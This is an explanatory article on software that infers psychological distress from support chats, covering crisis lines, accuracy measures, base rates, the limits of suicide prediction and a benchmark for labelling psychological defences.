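# Inferring users' psychological distress from support chats: limits and safeguards

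## Support chats, distress labels and measures of accuracy

Distress classifiers are programs that use the text of a support conversation to label the psychological state of the person asking for help. The label can be "crisis" or "no crisis", a score for how upset the person sounds, or the name of a psychological defence. Support services use these labels mainly to decide which messages a human should read first, and researchers use them to study how distressed people write and whether a conversation helps them. Researchers usually call the person asking for help the seeker and the other party the supporter, who may be a counsellor, a volunteer or software.

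The methods come from natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with ordinary text, and the labels come from clinical psychology and crisis work. Developers score a classifier by comparing its output with a reference label, which is a human judgement or a recorded fact about each message. The score therefore depends partly on who supplied the labels.

### Where the chats happen

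The stakes are highest on crisis lines. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the national line in the United States, is a network of more than 200 independent centres that answer calls, texts and web chats. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats between the launch in July 2022 and March 2026. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that the monthly average wait for a reply to a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. A counsellor may start with little more than a short survey and a zip code. An error can leave a person in danger waiting in a queue or, because counsellors can call emergency services, send responders to someone who did not need them.

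Volunteers with some training but no clinical licence provide peer support. People come to them about breakups, exam stress and loneliness, and most of these conversations are probably far from emergencies. Peer support and crisis work overlap, though, because on some crisis lines teenagers answer other teenagers, as in *Evaluating the Experience of Teen-to-Teen Crisis Line Volunteers*.

Cerebral, a US telehealth and therapy platform with over 200,000 patients, holds their diagnoses and treatment histories. Patients use its chat for appointments and prescriptions as well as emergencies. Swaminathan, López and colleagues describe the company's crisis detector in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023). It alerts staff who can open the patient's record.

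General chatbots such as ChatGPT involve no human supporter. The Washington Times (2026) reports a survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. RAND, the research organisation behind the survey, estimates that this is about 8.2 million people and reports that 63% of them had told nobody (*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). For those users, the software may be the only means of detecting distress.

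### Three families of label

Services use crisis or risk labels to prompt an action, but define them differently. Crisis Text Line, a US text service, reserves "imminent risk" for people who have suicidal desire, a specific plan, access to the means and an imminent timeframe, as its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains. Cerebral's label is much broader, covering possible suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence, self-injury without suicidal intent, and ambiguous messages such as "I need help". Sensitivity figures from the two services therefore cannot be compared directly.

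Emotion and severity labels describe how someone feels. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced ESConv, a public collection of support chats that much of this research uses. Seekers in ESConv chose one of seven emotions and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. Instead of using seekers' own ratings, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, had a language model give every message one of 38 emotion labels and then converted the labels into distress scores.

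The remaining family consists of theoretical constructs, states that a psychological theory posits and that seekers would rarely name in themselves. One is defence levels, which rank the ways people protect themselves from psychic pain. Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled these message by message in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*. Another is cognitive distortions, the rigid and exaggerated habits of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to loosen. In *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues (2026) counted these in 71,148 chats from a Dutch helpline by searching for listed expressions. Any message containing "I will never" counts as the distortion "fortune-telling", for example, so the search would also match harmless messages such as "I will never forget your kindness".

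### From a message to an action

A user of a therapy platform might send a message as mild as "I feel terrible about missing Monday, this week has been a lot. Could we move to Thursday?"

Cerebral's system would first check a rescheduling request containing "feel terrible" against 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. Because "feel terrible" is on the list, the message would go on to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Without a match, the system would have classed it as a non-crisis. The model uses the message's words and short phrases to estimate the probability that it needs a specialist's attention. If the estimate is 0.03, above the threshold of 0.01, a script that runs every ten minutes posts the message to a Slack channel with a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist reads it, sees that it is plainly a rescheduling request, and clicks "inappropriately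 flagged". That click is the reference label, so the message counts as a false alarm.

The low threshold reflects how the developers weighed missed crises against false alarms. They asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one real crisis, and after discussion they settled on 20. If missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a chat should be flagged when 20p exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability of a crisis. For a model whose probabilities are accurate, this puts the threshold at 1/21, or about 0.048, which is higher than the one deployed.

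If the model had returned 0.005, the system would have posted nothing. The ordinary care staff would still have read the message, and company policy requires them to pass any crisis to the specialists, who log it as a miss. Swaminathan and colleagues assumed that every other unflagged message was a correct negative, so a crisis that both the model and the staff overlooked would have been counted as a correct result.

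With the detector running, the daily median time for a message to reach a specialist was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with more than nine hours before. The earlier figure is an internal average rather than a median, so the comparison is imprecise, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large change. The study did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

Crisis lines often take their reference labels from the counsellor's notes. At a Louisiana centre that answers 988 contacts, counsellors must carry out a standardised risk assessment when a seeker reports suicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours, according to *Temperature extremes contribute to suicide-related help-seeking through multiple pathways*. Elsewhere, counsellors are less consistent. Guidelines call for at least three questions about suicide risk, yet *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*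 cites studies in which counsellors often did not ask. Seekers who are not asked may have no positive label, so a classifier trained on such records learns the counsellors' habits as well as the seekers' states. Labels can also come from surveys after the chat, which Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021) used for Shout, a free British text service, in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*. These surveys record the seeker's own view, but only for seekers who fill them in.

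### Screening, triage, monitoring and diagnosis

People use "detection" for four different jobs. Screening checks everyone, including people who have not asked for help with the problem, and picks out those who need a closer look. Cerebral's system screens messages this way. Triage takes people who have already asked for help and ranks them by urgency. At Crisis Text Line, an algorithm ranks the queue by severity and then a volunteer with about 30 hours of training takes the conversation, its founder, Nancy Lublin, told Tri States Public Radio (2020). Monitoring repeats the same measure on the same person to see whether anything has changed, as when someone seeking support rates the intensity of a feeling before and after a chat. Diagnosis is the conclusion that a person has a particular health condition, which a clinician normally reaches by applying set criteria to far more than one conversation.

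Different errors matter in triage, monitoring, screening and diagnosis. A triage ranking can overstate everyone's distress without harm if the order is right, but a monitoring score must mean the same thing in the tenth week as in the first. False alarms in screening are acceptable if the follow-up check is quick. A wrong diagnosis goes into a person's record and shapes their treatment.

Cerebral's data show how much a flag can differ from a diagnosis. About a third of the patients in its live test already had generalised anxiety disorder on their records, but the classifier used only the message text and returned only a flag. One of the four grounds for that flag is domestic violence, which is not a disorder.

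### What the accuracy figures count

Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 messages, 50 of which are crises by the reference label. The counts here are invented.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 920 | 925 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. It doesn't count false alarms, so a program that flags everything scores 100%. On an early test set of 481 messages, Cerebral's model reached 99% sensitivity by flagging roughly nine messages in ten.

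Specificity is the share of non-cases left unflagged, here 920 of 950, or 97%. It doesn't show how many people make up the other 3%, and it rises when the test includes many non-cases that are easy to recognize. In Cerebral's live month, specificity was 97% among the messages that passed the phrase filter, or about 270 false alarms. Calculated over all 102,471 patient messages, the same 270 false alarms give a specificity of about 99.7%, although the specialists have just as many messages to read.

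Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, here 45 of 75, or 60%. The person reading the alerts therefore reads 30 false alarms. PPV does not count the five missed cases, and it falls as true cases get rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Cerebral's PPV was 66% over the month but ranged from 48% to 85% from day to day.

Machine-learning papers use "precision" for PPV and "recall" for sensitivity. They often combine the two as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and comes to 0.72 for the crisis class here. F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, rather than weighting them 20 to one. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, which here is 0.85 (from 0.72 for crisis and 0.98 for no crisis). It is useful when one class dominates, because a program that never flagged anyone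 would be right about 95% of these messages but have a macro-F1 of only 0.49. *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026) reports on a contest in labelling defence levels, where one class made up 52% of the data and one team's entry reached 67.6% accuracy with a macro-F1 of only 0.33. Macro-F1 doesn't show which class the program gets wrong, and a class with a few dozen examples can move the average a lot.

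Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after allowing for chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In the table, the classifier and the reference label agree on 96.5% of messages. Because both are "no crisis" for most messages, chance alone would produce about 88% agreement, and kappa is 0.70.

Researchers mostly use kappa to check their human annotators, but it cannot show whether two raters share a mistake. In Na and colleagues' study, two trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.639 on defence levels. Gong and colleagues compared three language models' emotion labels for 705 seeker messages and found kappas of 0.62 to 0.68. The values are similar, but the language models may agree because they learned from much the same text, and no seeker in that comparison said whether the labels were right.

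### ESConv

ESConv is important in large part because few services can publish their transcripts. Its developers, thu-coai, offer it under a non-commercial licence on their *esconv* page. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies of emotional-support systems, gives work on ESConv its own category. Na and colleagues took their 200 dialogues from ESConv.

The people in it are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Applicants for the supporter role took a tutorial in helping skills, and 425 of 5,449 passed. Before chatting, the 532 seekers filled in a survey in which they chose one problem from a list of five and one emotion from seven, gave an intensity score and wrote a few lines about the situation. The project had 854 workers in all, so about a hundred must have been both supporters and seekers. Liu and colleagues had in mind the support that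 friends, family or peers give, rather than professional counselling.

*SocialSim* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes these workers as acting as seekers on predetermined topics. That description is slightly unfair, since in 75.2% of the chats the seeker reported a situation they were going through at the time, and the distress may well be genuine. But the workers came for a paid task and chose a problem from a list that included ongoing depression, job crisis, breakups, trouble with friends and academic pressure. Suicidal crisis was not on the list. "Depression" appears as both a problem and an emotion, and in both cases the worker selected the label without a clinical assessment.

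The researchers then selected chats in a way that favoured successful ones. They started with 2,472 chats and dropped those that the seeker left unfinished or that had fewer than 16 messages, leaving 1,342. They also favoured chats in which the seeker's intensity score fell by at least a point, and required seekers to write messages of reasonable length. In the remaining 1,053 chats, average intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14. Results on real helplines are more mixed. In a large study of a national suicide-prevention helpline, cited by ten Thij and colleagues, 45% of chat users felt less suicidal afterwards.

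The researchers changed even some of the seekers' self-ratings. In 130 chats, the score had not improved although everything else looked good. The researchers concluded that most of these seekers had read the scale backwards, and revised 92% of the scores. They may well have been right, but the reference labels for the revised chats now reflect an outsider's judgment.

Later work mostly uses an enlarged version of the dataset, with 1,300 chats. Gong and colleagues, for instance, use it as their "real" standard for judging machine-written conversations, and it is real in the sense that people wrote the chats. But good performance on it shows only that a classifier can label paid, cooperative writers with everyday troubles, who on average felt a good deal better after 23 minutes.

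## What a label inferred from chat can establish

A distress classifier can match its reference labels almost perfectly and still be wrong about the people who wrote the messages. Psychologists treat this as a problem of validity, meaning whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it.

### Construct and criterion validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a label measures the psychological state it names. Nobody can observe depression directly, so researchers test a depression label by comparing it with other measures. It should agree with other measures of depression, and less closely with measures of anxiety or loneliness. If it agrees equally well with all of them, it measures general unhappiness rather than depression specifically.

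Labels that rely on word counts have trouble telling related states such as loneliness and depression apart. *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, found 31 categories of words that correlated with loneliness, and 27 of them also correlated with depression. The correlations with loneliness were weak, at most 0.122 in either direction, so no single category accounted for more than about 1.5% of the variation. Some overlap is unavoidable because lonely people are often depressed too. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a study of how young adults write about their memories, also leaves open whether its markers reflect depression, anxiety or a general tendency towards bad moods. A service can tolerate this ambiguity if it only wants to know who is having a hard time, but the ambiguity matters much more if the service puts the word "depression" in somebody's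 record.

Criterion validity is how well a label agrees with an outside standard. This can be a measurement from the same time, such as a clinical interview on the day of the chat, or a later event, such as hospital treatment for self-harm. A label can have criterion validity without construct validity. For example, if messages sent at 3 a.m. came more often from people in crisis, a classifier could use the hour to predict crises even though the hour doesn't measure despair.

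Sensitivity, F1 and kappa measure agreement with a criterion. On many benchmarks, that criterion is only an annotator's reading of the same text the classifier gets.

### Distress, disorder and future behaviour

Suppose someone seeking support writes "I can't do this anymore." A reader might conclude that the message expresses distress, that the person is distressed now, that they have a depressive disorder, or that they will harm themselves. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence.

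A label inferred from chat can establish that a seeker expressed distress, because a second reader can check it against the text, but it cannot establish the seeker's current state, since people joke, exaggerate and hide things. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) cites a review in which roughly 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had not told anyone. The share is probably lower among people who have opened a support chat, but a classifier cannot label what a seeker leaves out. The intensity of suicidal thoughts also varies a lot over short periods, so a label that was right in the morning may be wrong by the evening.

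A disorder takes longer to establish. The standard American criteria for major depression require at least five symptoms within the same two weeks, along with marked distress or trouble functioning. The clinician also has to rule out other explanations, such as bipolar disorder or the effects of a drug. That means asking about sleep, appetite, work and earlier episodes, and often seeing the person again. One chat message is not enough, because someone whose partner left this morning can send the same sentence as someone who has felt hopeless for months.

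A better model can't remove this uncertainty if the text stays the same. If 30 of every 100 people who send a particular message are thinking about suicide, the best possible estimate from that message alone is 30%. A "yes" label would be wrong for 70 of them, and a "no" label would be wrong for 30. More information helps, and a supporter can get it by asking a question. A general chatbot with months of conversation also has far more evidence than a classifier reading one message, but that evidence is still limited to what the user chose to type.

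Predicting future behaviour is harder still, even when the person's present state is known. Teismann and colleagues describe a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years after they completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. People who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as people who reported none, but the risks were only 0.3% and 0.03%. The association is weaker in some groups of patients. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* reports a meta-analysis of patients with mood disorders in which suicidal thoughts were associated with 1.49 times the odds of suicide, with a confidence interval (0.92 to 2.42) that includes no effect. Some people also have no warning signs to detect. In studies that Teismann and colleagues cite, 11 to 17% of respondents said they had neither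 suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt.

### Group and language differences

The same words can be stronger evidence of distress in one group than in another. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half White, with their PHQ-9 scores. The two groups were similar in age and gender. More severe depression was associated with more use of "I", "me" and "my" among White participants but not among Black participants.

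The researchers then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts. Predictions from a model trained on White participants' posts had a correlation of 0.392 with the scores of other White participants, but only 0.132 with those of Black participants. The model therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in one group and 2% in the other. A model trained on Black participants' posts did no better for Black participants, with a correlation of 0.126, yet reached 0.204 for White participants. A lack of Black writers in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

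De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is very public and that people who face prejudice may discuss mental illness only in private. He also points out that BERT, the language model in the study, was trained only on books and Wikipedia. The privacy objection is a good reason not to apply the figure of 0.132 to support chats, but it doesn't show that the gap disappears there. BERT did worse than simpler word features in all four comparisons, so the weak results don't depend on BERT, but current models are far more capable and might do better. Running the same comparison on private chats with a current model would address both objections.

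Rai and colleagues recorded race but not dialect, so their results can't show how much of the difference is due to dialect. Their software grouped words into topics, and the topic they labelled self-criticism included "i'ma" alongside "mess" and "wreck". "I'ma" is a contraction of "I'm going to" that is common in African American English. People who use it routinely could therefore score higher on self-criticism without criticising themselves more than other people do.

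Pronoun use is also hard to interpret in real support chats. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* examined chats from krisenchat, a German service for children and adolescents. Users who wrote "I" more often were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms, but female users and those who identified as diverse also wrote it more often than male users did. A classifier that relied on "I" would therefore tend to flag girls more often than boys. Some of the additional flags would be correct, since depression is more common among girls, but a developer would have to compare the error rates within each gender to find out how many.

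Grammar may also affect whether "I" is a marker of depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between use of "I" and the severity of depression in Korean, whose speakers often drop the pronoun. But its participants all had bipolar disorder, which might also explain the result. Chinese speakers can drop pronouns too, yet Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with depressive symptoms used "I" more when they recalled negative memories. So grammar alone probably doesn't explain the Korean result, and developers can't predict from theory alone which markers will work in another language. The only safe course is to test the markers in each language, which is rarely done. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence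 chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies and found no cross-cultural evaluation in any of them.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Because PPV falls as true cases get rarer, even a valid label can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Bayes' rule shows how far it falls, using the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate, which is how common true cases are among the messages:

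PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all messages that are true alerts, and the denominator adds the share that are false alarms.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives realistic accuracy figures from two tests of a crisis filter made by the health technology company Verily. Sensitivity was 0.990 and specificity 0.992 on the company's own messages, against 0.982 and 0.859 on messages from another source. Using the first pair of figures and a base rate of 2%, true alerts make up 0.990 × 0.02 = 0.0198 of all messages and false alarms make up 0.008 × 0.98 = 0.00784. PPV is 0.0198 ÷ 0.02764, or about 72%. The table repeats the calculation for a million messages and adds a base rate of 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT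 users whose conversations show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Base rate | True alerts | Missed crises | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 / 0.992 | 2% | 19,800 | 200 | 7,840 | 72% |
| 0.990 / 0.992 | 0.15% | 1,485 | 15 | 7,988 | 16% |
| 0.982 / 0.859 | 2% | 19,640 | 360 | 138,180 | 12% |
| 0.982 / 0.859 | 0.15% | 1,473 | 27 | 140,789 | 1% |

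The number of false alarms hardly changes when crises become rarer, because nearly all messages are non-crises either way. True alerts fall by more than 90%, and PPV falls with them. The fall in specificity from 0.992 to 0.859 means almost 18 times as many false alarms. Sensitivity barely differs between the two tests and has little effect on the result.

None of this is visible when half of the test messages are crises, as in both of these tests. At a base rate of 50%, the same two pairs of figures give PPVs of 99% and 87%. The base rate in real services is far lower. Cerebral's figures for its live month imply that true alerts made up about 0.5% of patient messages.

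In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged message is a true case equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). This ratio is about 124 for the better pair of figures and 7 for the worse pair. At a base rate of 2%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 49, so a classifier needs a likelihood ratio of 49 for a flag to be as likely right as wrong.

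### Moving the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more crises but also raises more false alarms. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that 200 of 10,000 messages are crises, and that the scores of crisis and non-crisis messages form two bell curves of equal width with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. This would be a good classifier, because it would score a random crisis message higher than a random non-crisis message 96% of the time. Researchers call this measure the area under the curve, or AUC.

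| Threshold | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 187 | 13 | 1,555 | 11% |
| Middle | 138 | 62 | 223 | 38% |
| High | 62 | 138 | 13 | 83% |

A company could truthfully advertise that this classifier catches 93% of crises or that 83% of its alerts are correct, but the classifier can't achieve both at the same threshold. Either figure is of little use without the threshold and the other error rate.

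The best row depends on how much harm each error does. Cerebral's team settled on counting one missed crisis as equal to 20 false alarms, and at that ratio the middle threshold results in the least harm of the three. Once a missed crisis is as bad as about 27 false alarms, the low threshold is better. The choice is partly moral, and it also depends on how many alerts the staff can read.

### Predicting suicide

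*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction of these outcomes was only slightly better than chance, with no improvement over that time. Most of the studies tested risk factors one at a time, which is not how clinicians assess risk, and the review recommended moving to machine learning.

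Clinical scales combine several factors and predict better than single factors do, but they are still inaccurate. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of 70 studies. Of the patients whom the instruments classed as high risk, 5.5% died by suicide during the follow-up. The PPV for self-harm, which is more common, was 26.3%. Carter and colleagues also repeat an old calculation by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny for a psychiatric ward where 500 in 100,000 patients die by suicide each year. A test with 99% sensitivity and specificity, which is far more accurate than any existing test of suicide risk, would have a PPV of just 33% on that ward.

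Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Overall accuracy was 0.80 or higher for most models, but the positive predictive value for suicide death, the share of flagged people who died by suicide, was mostly 1% or less. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model with the same pattern. Its AUC for suicide death was 0.861, and the 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the deaths, compared with the 5% expected from picking visits at random. Still, only 0.26% of the patients in that top group died by suicide within 90 days, and more than half of the deaths followed visits with lower scores.

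The largest recent synthesis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and reached much the same result. In studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die. PPV was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. Sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies, which pick known cases and compare them with other people, but 46% in studies that followed patients. High figures from samples that researchers have balanced by hand may therefore overstate accuracy. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that the algorithms were no better than the old scales. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide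 in Adolescents* found a similar pattern for self-injury in young people, with a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 96%.

Predicting suicide over shorter periods produces more false positives for each correct prediction, but crisis services mostly need to know who is at risk tonight. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. There would be about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day, because very few people die by suicide on any given day, even in a high-risk group.

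Findings like these have shaped clinical guidance. In 2022, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised against using risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*. NICE advised staff to ask instead what the person needs and how to keep them safe. This advice is about care after self-harm, so it doesn't directly cover software that orders a chat queue. But a service that turned people away because of a low score would be making the kind of decision NICE warns against.

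Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) dispute that the matter is closed, noting in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* that NICE's evidence review on this point contained only two studies. They examined 167 models, of which researchers had tested only 14 on new data, and identified five that performed well in those tests. They also found that every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe, who co-wrote the paper, helped to develop one of the five models, OxMIS.

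This disagreement is narrower than it looks because the two groups ask different questions. Seyedsalehi and colleagues ask whether a model ranks people correctly and whether its probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 2% of people who score 2% go on to harm themselves. Spittal and colleagues ask whether a "high risk" label is right about the individual who gets it. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, since an accurate score of 2% is useful information but a poor reason to treat someone as if they were about to die.

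### Detecting present distress

Most distress classifiers in support chats have an easier task than predicting suicide. If a seeker writes that they want to die, the classifier only has to recognise what the message says. A supporter can then check the label by asking the seeker, rather than waiting a year for an outcome. The poor record of suicide prediction therefore does not show that software cannot recognise a plain statement of suicidal intent. The task becomes harder when seekers are less direct. De Freitas reports that many apps respond more appropriately to explicit statements of a mental health problem than to vague ones.

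Responding to someone's present distress doesn't require predicting what will happen to them. Teismann and colleagues compare it with treating chest pain, where doctors respond to how serious the symptoms are without first estimating who will die. They add that the statistical problem remains, since most people who seem severely suicidal will not die by suicide in the near term. Forcing someone into hospital solely because they seem severely suicidal raises much the same ethical objections as acting on a risk score.

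How much a low PPV matters depends on what happens after a user is flagged. Whiting and Fazel (2019), in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, point out that doctors consider prescribing statins to people with a 7.5% chance of a heart attack or similar event within ten years. More than 90 of every 100 such patients would have had no event even without the drug, yet few people call the risk calculator useless. Whiting and Fazel also argue that critics should compare the models with current practice. In a national survey in England and Wales, clinicians had rated more than three-quarters of the psychiatric patients who died by suicide as low or no risk at their last contact.

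The comparison with statins is incomplete because trials have shown that statins prevent heart attacks, whereas *Suicide prediction models* (2020) says that the evidence needed on how well interventions prevent suicide does not yet exist. The paper recommends judging a tool by its net benefit for one specific decision. Net benefit is the number of true alerts minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true alert.

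For a chat service, the same flag can therefore justify one response but not another. At a PPV of 16%, about five in six flags concern someone who is not in crisis. If a supporter asks "Are you thinking about suicide?", those people lose a minute and may even be glad that somebody asked. If the service sends the police, about five in six visits go to the wrong person.

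## Benchmark evidence: labelling psychological defences in support chats

Psychological defences such as denial are supposed to work without the person noticing, so support seekers hardly ever state them, though some say outright that they want to die. A classifier therefore has to infer defences from the purpose a message serves for its writer. In December 2025, Na and colleagues presented PsyDefConv, which they believe is the first public set of support chats with defence labels. It became the basis of PsyDefDetect, a contest at BioNLP 2026, a workshop on biomedical language processing. The winning program labelled 70% of the test messages correctly, but its macro-F1 was only 0.420.

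### The Defense Mechanism Rating Scales

The labels come from the Defense Mechanism Rating Scales (DMRS), which J. Christopher Perry developed to rate people from transcripts of interviews and therapy sessions. *The Hierarchy of Defense Mechanisms* (Di Giuseppe and Perry, 2021) sorts 30 defence mechanisms into seven levels, from least to most adaptive. Levels 1 to 4 count as immature, 5 and 6 as neurotic, and 7 as mature. "Neurotic" here means the middle of the range, where someone can face either the feeling or the thought behind a conflict, but not both together.

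Na and colleagues added two labels. "No Defense" covers greetings, thanks and other messages that keep a conversation going, and "Needs More Information" covers messages too ambiguous to judge. The invented messages below show how a seeker who has just lost a job might write at each level.

| Label | Some of its mechanisms | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 No Defense | none | "Hi, thanks for talking to me." |
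| 1 Action | acting out, passive aggression | "I went home and started a fight with my brother." |
| 2 Major Image-Distorting | splitting people into all good and all bad | "My manager is evil and so is everyone who works for her." |
| 3 Disavowal | denial, rationalisation, projection | "She only fired me because she was jealous." |
| 4 Minor Image-Distorting | devaluation, idealisation | "It was a job for idiots anyway." |
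| 5 Neurotic | repression, displacement | "I've been snapping at the dog all week and I don't know why." |
| 6 Obsessional | intellectualisation, isolation of affect | "They had to cut a third of the staff, so it was rational." |
| 7 High-Adaptive | humour, anticipation, turning to others | "I'm gutted. I'm seeing a friend tonight to talk it through." |
| 8 Needs More Information | none | "Maybe." |

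Level 0 in PsyDefConv means "No Defense", but in clinical studies it can mean nearly the opposite. Di Giuseppe and Perry use it for psychotic defences.

The same sentence can be a defence or a statement of fact. If the manager really was jealous, the level 3 message is an accurate report. Under the annotators' handbook, factual criticism alone does not count as a defence, but annotators who have only the chat can't check the facts.

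A label can also depend on something the seeker left out. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at PsyDefDetect*, give an example from the training data in which a seeker, asked how they are, replies "I'm OK. Just dealing with a lot of unknowns." The reference label is level 6, because the seeker mentions a difficulty without expressing the feeling one would expect, although the reply reads like level 7, a conscious effort to manage distress. The reply might also be ordinary politeness towards a stranger.

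Clinical raters have much more material to work from. *Defensive Functioning of Individuals Diagnosed With Gender Dysphoria* describes how they take a verbatim transcript, count each defence and divide each count by the total. This gives a profile of the whole person, with an overall score from 1 to 7. A quicker version, the DMRS-Q, also covers a whole interview. In *Maternal attachment state of mind and defensive functioning in pregnancy*, one certified rater sorted 150 statements by how much the pattern in each contributed to a mother's defensive functioning.

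Na and colleagues labelled levels rather than individual mechanisms because raters need evidence from different times and situations to tell mechanisms apart, and a short chat doesn't provide it. Levels are broader, so annotators can agree on them more easily. But someone who denies having a problem and someone who blames it on others both get level 3, although a therapist might respond to them quite differently. Levels can also be hard to tell apart. To separate level 6 from level 7, an annotator has to judge whether a feeling accompanies the thought, and one message often doesn't show that.

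### Two annotators and a machine assistant

PsyDefConv contains 200 ESConv chats, which Na and colleagues sampled to keep the original mix of problems and emotions. Two co-authors with expertise in psychology and language processing labelled all 2,336 seeker messages. For each message, they could read the earlier part of the chat but not what came after.

The annotators first trained in four rounds of ten chats, 461 messages in all, and met after each round to discuss disagreements and revise the handbook. A program called DMRS Co-Pilot suggested labels throughout. The December 2025 version of Na and colleagues' paper also gives the share of messages for which both annotators found the program's suggestions helpful.

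| Training round | Kappa | Both found the suggestion helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 | 58.1% |
| 2 | 0.426 | 54.1% |
| 3 | 0.642 | 60.2% |
| 4 | 0.667 | 67.3% |

The dip in the second round followed a change to a simpler protocol. Kappa was 0.639 over the full dataset. If both annotators used the labels in roughly the proportions of the final dataset, they would agree on about 31% of messages by chance. That kappa would then mean they agreed on about 75% of messages and had to settle the other 580 or so by discussion.

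Di Giuseppe and Perry warn that training people to rate defences reliably takes a long time. Forty practice chats is probably not much training. The organisers of the PsyDefDetect contest mention on its website, as a "fun fact", that "the author" annotated the dataset while attending a conference in Vienna. This may not describe the whole process, but Na and colleagues do not report how their labels compare with those of certified DMRS raters.

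DMRS Co-Pilot uses a language model to guess what is putting the seeker under stress, check which of the 150 DMRS statements seem relevant, rate the evidence for those, and recommend a first and second choice of level. The annotators worked "double-blind", so neither saw the other's labels, but both saw the same recommendations. Shared recommendations can lead two annotators to agree when they would otherwise have differed.

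In a hypothetical example, two annotators working without suggestions would agree on 65 of every 100 messages, for a kappa of 0.49. If the suggestions lead them to choose the same label for 10 of the other 35, agreement rises to 75% and kappa to 0.64, even though neither annotator has become better at recognising defences.

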